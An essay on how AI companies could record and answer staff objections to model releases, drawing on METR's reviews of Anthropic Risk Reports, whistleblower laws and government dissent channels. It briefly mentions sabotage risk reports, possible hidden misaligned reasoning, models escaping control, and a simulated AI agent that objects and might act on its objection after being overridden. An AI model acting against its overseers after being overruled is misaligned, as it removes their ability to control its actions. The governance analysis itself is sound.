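An outside reviewer can sometimes publish a criticism that an employee could only send to the board. Anthropic asks reviewers of its Risk Reports to explain in a public document whether they disagree with any of the main claims, but it doesn't have to publish staff comments on the same report.

The most important published disagreement so far is about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold, which the company reaches if it sees or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up, but one of less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under a factor of 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely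 too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

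METR was surely right about the wording. Anthropic's example of its threshold assumes that in a normal year, more computing power and better methods together multiply a model's effective scale by 9. At twice the normal rate of progress, a year would multiply it by 81, and at 1.97 times the normal rate, by about 76. Probably no one can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell those apart.

The difference matters more for the company's obligations. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the policy's threshold, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. Below the threshold, the review is mostly voluntary, although the trust can ask for one. To its credit, Anthropic let METR do a review anyway, but a company less open to criticism could avoid one for a long time by staying at 1.97, below the threshold.

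Outside review is only a partial substitute for recorded objections from staff. METR's review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. By comparison, the State Department normally answers a dissent message within 12 weeks. Readers also have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing.

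Anthropic had more control over a review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a company vetoes a review, outsiders may never hear of it, so the published reviews are weak evidence of how well companies take criticism.

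METR's disagreement seems to have had some effect on Anthropic's documents. METR had reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. One of METR's criticisms was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. That was close to what the two disagreed about in November. But rewriting a report isn't the same as changing a release decision, and METR had no vote on any release.

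Companies could also publish what their own reviewers think. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with a review by its own staff and another by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identifies the internal reviewers as the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Publishing the internal review is the closest an AI company has come to the FDA's practice of publishing reviewers' opinions. A team whose job is to find weaknesses risks less than an engineer who objects on her own initiative, but it's also somewhat like a permanent devil's advocate, whose criticisms colleagues may learn to expect.

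### What California protects

The main American law on AI whistleblowing is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to silence them by contract. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of these things:

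- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated the act.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

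SB 53 can protect an employee who is wrong about the danger, as long as she has reasonable cause for her belief. Two sensible engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe, and the worried one may still have reasonable cause, so the law protects some contested judgments. American civil servants who disclose a bad policy get no protection for such judgments.

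The size of the danger is the harder requirement to meet. Staff who objected to Bard and to the flattering version of GPT-4o were worried about harm to one or a few people at a time. So was Robbie Miller, who warned Uber about its test cars. The seven deaths on Challenger would also be far too few. An employee could meet the test by objecting to a model that might help terrorists make a virus, but most of the objections that outsiders know about would fall far short of it.

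The law also protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would cover her if she reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal. OpenAI lets anyone use its anonymous hotline, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats all its staff as covered, but a court wouldn't have to do the same.

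Under SB 53, protected reports can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't cover reports to journalists, so it doesn't protect the two dozen people who told a reporter last month about their fears over unreleased models.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously, and must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy didn't explicitly commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

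These rules give an insider a much firmer right to an answer than the companies' own policies do, but they are slow compared with a release. A company could receive a warning, launch the model three weeks later and still send its first update on time.

SB 53 is more useful if the company retaliates. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Auditors at the nuclear regulator found that some objectors' ratings had fallen but couldn't prove why. Under California's rule, the employer would have carried much of the burden of proof.

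### Europe, New York and Washington

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act from August 2026. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months of the acknowledgement. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. OpenAI's European appendix also extends protection to former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders.

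The AI Act broadens what counts as wrongdoing under this law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who thinks a new model's safeguards are inadequate can argue that the company is breaking the law. OpenAI's appendix covers good-faith reports even when it's uncertain how the law applies. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act goes further, and treats staff's freedom to challenge decisions about systemic risk as one sign of a healthy company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

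New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature removed whistleblower protections that were in an early draft, so workers in New York rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects employees who disclose or object to a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike California's AI-specific law, it has no 50-casualty threshold, so it would cover more objections to AI releases.

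British law is similar, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It can protect a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the information tends to show a likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual" and that the disclosure is in the public interest.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports, including internal ones, about violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. That last category would cover many objections to releases. Congress had not passed the bill when AIWI wrote its assessment in January 2026, and the bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January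 2027.

Without it, federal protection is patchy. AIWI points out that under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, the main financial whistleblower law doesn't protect people who report only inside their company. It also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show a higher risk, because most whistleblowers may report internally first. If 95% do, they could make up over 90% of the cases and still be safer than people who go straight to a regulator.

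### Turning a judgment into a breach

The government's dissent channels don't offer much of a legal model, because legal protection for using one was still "untested" when Van Schooten and Schwellenbach reviewed them. AIWI notes that an AI company's internal policy doesn't normally create rights that an employee can enforce in court, so it offers even weaker protection.

Objectors therefore have a good reason to describe a disagreement as a violation. SB 53 makes this easier because large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it. An employee who reports a reasonable belief that a release would break the framework is reporting a violation, even if the danger is far from catastrophic. She would have to check which document applies. Anthropic, for example, deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

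This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a framework requires a particular test before every release, anyone who notices that the company skipped it has a protected complaint, but if it requires only a reasonable assessment of the risk, an employee who objects has only her opinion that the assessment wasn't reasonable. Companies also have honest reasons to be vague. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A precise rule written in 2024 might also well be useless by now.

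Recasting an objection this way can also leave the original objection unanswered. Suppose an engineer accepts all the test results for a new model but thinks the remaining risk is too high. To be safer legally, she instead complains that the risk assessment was incomplete. An investigator finds that her colleagues did everything the framework required and closes the case. The company has handled her complaint properly, but nobody has told her why the risk is worth taking.

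## What AI organisations could adopt

An AI company could promise, without waiting for a new law, that an engineer who records her dissent from a release decision will get a reply to her original argument. Governments have run similar procedures for decades, though these differ in who has to reply and whether the decision is delayed until they do.

| Procedure | When staff object | Who must answer | Does the decision wait? | Published? | Known effect on decisions | Known effect on objectors |
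| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Often after the decision | Policy Planning Staff | No | Rarely, except by leak | A few small changes | Some lost posts or got bad ratings |
| Dissent in an intelligence estimate | Before | Nobody | No | In part | Little in 2002 | Not known |
| NASA formal dissent | After a manager decides | The next manager up | Usually | No | NASA reports benefits, without figures | Not known |
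| NRC non-concurrence | Before | A manager above the signer | Normally | Sometimes | Unclear | Some reported worse ratings |
| NRC differing opinion | After | Usually the head of the office concerned | No | Sometimes | Some policies clarified | Some reported reprisals |
| British ministerial direction | Before | The minister | Until the minister signs | Normally | Some ministers reportedly back down | Officials shed the blame |
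| FDA drug reviews | Before | The drug centre's leaders | Not always | Yes, for approved drugs | Unclear | Not known |
| OpenAI safety concern | Before or after | Compliance | No | No | Not known | Not known |
| Comment on an Anthropic Risk Report | Before | Nobody | No | No | Not known | Not known |

After reviewing the dissent channels at six federal agencies, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach concluded that "there appear to be few public success stories" in which dissent changed a policy or even made leaders seriously reconsider it. Staff seldom used some lesser-known channels. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) opened one in 2011, and Donald Steinberg, who helped create it, could remember only one use in his time there. The FDA's drug centre received two requests for its formal review panel in nine years and rejected both.

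Some successes are probably unknown even to the objector, and José Garzón's may be one of them. In 2013 he used the USAID channel to complain that the agency employed too few Hispanic people, and he later wrote that his dissent "bounced like a dead cat". But Steinberg said that the agency had changed its hiring standards in response, after finding that its master's degree requirement screened out a disproportionate share of minority applicants.

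### Proposals for AI developers

The proposal closest to a government dissent channel is in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is about a government programme to build artificial general intelligence. It recommends a process for resolving disagreements, modelled on the NRC's process for differing opinions, with a right of appeal and open to contractors as well as employees. It also suggests that the project's internal auditors could run this process.

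Internal auditors check an organisation's controls and report to its board, not to the managers they check. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that these auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers at AI companies. He warned that audits add friction and that senior managers can capture the auditors.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that auditors could examine a company's rules for approving releases, passing concerns upwards and overruling safety controls. They expect these audits to cause little delay because they add paperwork but don't touch the model. Auditing the model itself can hold up a release directly and requires scarce specialists. A dissent channel would need both kinds of audit. An auditor could check in an afternoon whether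 the chief executive had answered an objection, but specialists might need weeks to find out whether the model can do what the objector fears.

Another proposal uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to releasing future models only after their safety cases pass internal review. Safety cases would suit recorded objections well, because an objector could point to the exact step she rejects and the company could print her objection beside it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls current approaches to safety cases "nascent" and finds little guidance on how to fit the results of a risk analysis into a safety case.

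A company could also poll its staff anonymously. Anthropic already uses staff surveys as evidence in its Risk Reports, and METR (2026) recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer choices. Those surveys cover how employees use the models, but Anthropic could also ask whether they agree with the report. It promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, who would be informed enough to answer. If 30 of them thought the report understated the risk, the chief executive would learn how many shared that concern, which one signed objection wouldn't show.

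The poll should also include a question about what people still want to know. The manager who polled Columbia's engineers didn't ask this. AIWI is running an anonymous survey at six AI developers about how they manage risk, but it has promised not to compare or rank them. Outsiders will probably learn what a company's staff think of a particular report only if the company runs its own poll.

### Who objects, when, and who investigates

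There is fairly good evidence that objections work better when they are raised before a decision. The other features below are mostly plausible, but their support comes from one or two cases or from an organisation's account of itself.

In Philip Tetlock's experiment, people considered the other side least after they had committed themselves. State Department analysts got most of their criticisms of Colin Powell's speech accepted because it was still a draft. By contrast, the diplomat Joseph Cassidy used the Dissent Channel to criticise the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion. He heard long afterwards that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". OpenAI asks staff to file a safety concern if discussion isn't addressing it, which may push formal objections towards the end of the process.

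A company can get objections earlier by asking for signatures on drafts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* shows an NRC inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant with a sign-off block that lets reviewers of a draft mark their non-concurrence. An AI company could send its draft safety report to everyone who contributed to it and ask them each to mark "agree", "disagree but can accept it" or "object". They would then have to answer in writing, whereas Thiokol's engineers stayed silent when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. AI agents may also raise objections, as one did in a simulation described in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026). A company should therefore decide who answers those objections and who is accountable if an agent is overridden and acts on its objection anyway.

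The objector and the person in charge of the release should next write a joint statement of the facts, as NASA requires. If Google had done this for Bard, its leaders would have had a written record that the reviewers wanted to stop the release. The evidence for this step is NASA's own favourable account, which has no figures, and the experiments on hidden profiles, which give some indirect support.

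Someone outside the dispute should then investigate, and the objector should help choose that person, as at the NRC. Nobody has compared the rulings of the NRC's panels with those of panels that managers picked alone, but an objector is more likely to accept an unfavourable ruling from someone she nominated. Without this step, the losing side's argument may go without formal review, as it did in the FDA's dispute over eteplirsen.

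The Energy Department, which based its process partly on the NRC's, requires an official who wants to depart from the panel's recommendation to get approval from someone more senior. An AI company could copy that rule. It would have a harder time finding independent reviewers, because most of the qualified people on its staff probably own its shares. An outside reviewer could help if the company gives them enough information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company gave it a draft of the internal critical review and answered more than two dozen questions.

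Some objectors will want to hide their names, but nobody can ask the writer of a fully anonymous message a question or tell her what came of it. At CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for British transport workers, analysts know who the reporter is but don't tell the employer, so they can pass questions and answers between the two. This would work less well in a small testing team at an AI company, where colleagues could probably guess from an objection's contents who had written it.

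Confidentiality also can't replace protection from punishment. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the American ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates for using the Dissent Channel. The inspector general confirmed this the following year, and she was formally reprimanded but kept her job. An AI company could have its auditors compare objectors' later ratings and promotions with those of similar colleagues. There is better evidence for reducing the risk of speaking up than for most of these features. Workers filed more justified safety complaints when higher unemployment benefits reduced the financial loss from being fired.

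The deadline for ruling on an objection has to fit the release schedule. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. The State Department's limit of 60 working days is 84 calendar days, about three quarters of that cycle. The NRC's old target for a differing opinion was about 189 calendar days, so a company using it might release the next model before ruling on an objection to the last one. The NRC's new limit for a non-concurrence is 15 business days, or 21 calendar days, about a fifth of the cycle. If the company misses its deadline, the release should wait, because otherwise leaders could defeat an objection by ignoring it.

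### Overrides, appeals and publication

A chief executive who overrides an objection should sign a statement accepting the risk in her own name, and should know from the start that she will have to. British ministers do something similar, and Michael Griffin publicly defended his decision to fly STS-121 before the launch. European rules already require some developers to give their reasons for releasing a model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A company could add to those reasons the objection and the name of the person who overrode it.

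The objector should write the description of the risk, or at least approve it. Otherwise the description may be misleading, as it was before the Challenger and Starliner launches. Even an accurate description won't stop someone from signing off on a release if they are more worried about a different mistake, as Janet Woodcock was when she approved eteplirsen.

An objector who is overruled should be able to appeal to the board, or one of its committees, before the release. Michael Markley's objection about nuclear fuel tests failed at first and changed the NRC's policies only because he appealed. Anthropic already sends staff comments on Risk Reports to its board, but normally after the chief executive has approved the report. A board of part-time directors can't rerun the tests, so it should mainly decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. It shouldn't just check that everyone followed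 the procedure, which was all the FDA's appeal board was allowed to do.

The company should then publish the number and subjects of the objections in the safety report that accompanies the model. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach recommend that federal agencies publish similar information every year, including claims of retaliation and how the agency resolved them. The company should also say how many people it asked, because one objection among 5 reviewers means something different from one among 50. Publishing this might persuade staff that the process is real. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many insiders don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing system, and that one felt uncomfortable asking about it.

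Anthropic has already shown that a company can publish criticism without first resolving it. It released its pilot sabotage report alongside reviews, without endorsing every criticism in them or waiting for everyone to agree. In its review, METR (2025) objected that Claude Opus 4 might be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. METR said this slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion, but it still didn't expect a significant risk of sabotage. That is a good format for a published objection because readers can see how much the disagreement matters to whoever raised it.

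Some details of an objection would have to stay secret. Anthropic gave the redacted text of its April 2026 risk report to its internal critics and to its technical employees more broadly, and said it would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. An objector could have the same right to comment on what the company cuts from her objection.

Finally, someone should check later whether the objector was right. None of the organisations in the table is known to do this routinely, so it is the least tested feature. But without it, a company can't tell good objectors from people who object to everything. The check is much easier if both sides write down beforehand what they expect to happen.

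### An invented release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 15 working days. In its official security test, the model had two hours to break into each of 40 practice networks and failed every time. A tester then gave it ten hours, and it broke into three.

- Day 1: The company sends the draft safety report to the 46 people who worked on it.
- Day 3: The tester marks "object", and the other 45 mark one of the other two choices. She writes that the official test was too short, predicts at least six break-ins if the model gets 20 hours, and asks for a four-week delay. An auditor accepts the objection. The chief executive learns that she can't approve the release without answering it, and that she will have to sign for any override.
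- Day 5: The tester and the release manager finish their joint statement. They agree on both sets of results. They disagree about whether the company's filter for hacking requests would stop a determined criminal.
- Days 6 to 9: Two reviewers, one of them from the tester's list, run the 20-hour test. The model breaks into seven networks without the filter and one with it.
- Day 10: The reviewers conclude that the test was too short but that the filter removes most of the danger. They recommend a two-hour limit on unsupervised work for customers whose identity the company hasn't checked.
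- Day 11: The chief executive adopts the limit and refuses the delay. She signs a statement accepting the risk that someone will evade the filter and break into a real network. She puts the chance of a known break-in within 90 days at 5%, while the tester puts it at 30%.
- Day 12: The tester appeals to the board's safety committee.
- Day 14: The committee hears both sides and lets the decision stand.
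- Day 15: The company releases the model. Its safety report states that one of 46 people objected, summarises the dispute and the new test, and names the chief executive as the person who overrode the request for a delay. It leaves out the hacking methods and, because she asked, the tester's name.
- Ninety days after the release: An auditor looks for break-ins and finds none.

The company overruled the tester on the delay, but it made changes because of her that left customers with a safer product. A count of overrides would not show those changes, so the company should publish them too.

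Her prediction about the 20-hour test was correct. The three months without a known break-in are only slight evidence against her other forecast, a 30% chance of a break-in. Someone who had thought the 5% and 30% estimates equally likely to be right should now put the chance that 5% was right at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. After ten similar releases without a break-in, that chance would be about 95%. The company therefore needs to keep these forecasts for years and check how well it would have detected a break-in.

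### Objections to adopting it

Many executives would worry first about delay, since a competitor could release its model while they were still hearing an appeal. In the invented case, the procedure took no extra time because it ran alongside other preparations. If the tester had found the problem on day 14, the same steps would have delayed the release by about two weeks. If that happened to one release in five, the average delay would be about three days, or less than 3% of a 110-day cycle. That seems acceptable for most products, but it would be harder to justify for an urgent fix to a dangerous model already in use. The company would therefore need an emergency route, like NASA's option of presenting a dispute orally and writing it up later.

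Some objections will be frivolous, and some will be strategic. An employee who thinks nobody should release advanced AI could object to every model, and a manager could use an objection to hold back a rival team's product. Existing channels haven't had this problem on a large scale. The NRC now gets about ten or fewer objections a year from a staff of thousands. But many of its employees are afraid to object, and a company that removed this fear would get more objections, including more bad ones. AI staff may also be more eager to object than nuclear inspectors, given that hundreds of people at OpenAI signed a petition about the pace of the industry.

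The company could combine objections that make the same argument and refer to its earlier answer unless something has changed. It could also delay a release only for objections that describe a serious harm and identify evidence that would settle or narrow the question. The requirement to identify evidence shouldn't exclude experts like Roger Boisjoly and OpenAI's testers, who couldn't quantify their worries but could have said what further tests they wanted.

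Lawyers have a stronger complaint about recording dissent. If a model harms someone, the victim's lawyers can demand the recorded objection and use it to show a jury that the company knew of the risk. The jury won't see the objections that turned out to be false alarms. A cautious company lawyer might therefore tell staff to raise concerns by telephone, to avoid creating a written record.

A company that has already published a summary has less to lose when a court demands the file, and a record showing that it answered an objection carefully may help its defence. But some companies would probably pay more in court because they had kept honest records. Legislators could restrict the use of recorded objections as evidence of fault, much as American courts restrict the use of repairs made after an accident. That would make staff and lawyers less nervous about writing things down, but it would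 also make the executive less afraid of a later inquiry, and that fear is one reason to expect the record to make her careful.

Leaks are a related worry. Transformer reports that executives fear making their companies unmanageable or giving staff an excuse to release trade secrets, and several of the State Department's best-known dissent messages did leak. But staff also leak without a formal channel, as the two dozen people who spoke to a reporter about unreleased models did. A good channel might reduce the temptation. According to Computer Weekly, the Right to Warn letter, published by AI employees in 2024, accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate internal process once one exists. The company can also keep dangerous technical details in a separate file that only the reviewers and decision-makers can open.

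The most troubling objection is that the procedure could help a chief executive who has no intention of listening. She could hold the meetings, sign the form and tell a court that she had considered everything, much as Lyndon Johnson's advisers heard out George Ball and then escalated the Vietnam War. Auditors could go along with this if they depend on her for their pay and promotion. No procedure can create commitment from leaders, which was arguably the most important factor in making dissent work, according to a study for the NRC cited by Van Schooten and Schwellenbach.

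Publishing the number of objections and their outcomes makes it harder for a company to pretend that it considers dissent. Suppose a company reports 30 objections over two years, none of which led to a new test, a safeguard or a delay. The chief executive may still have been right to proceed each time, if the possible harms were small. But the board could read the 30 files and ask the objectors whether anyone had answered their arguments.
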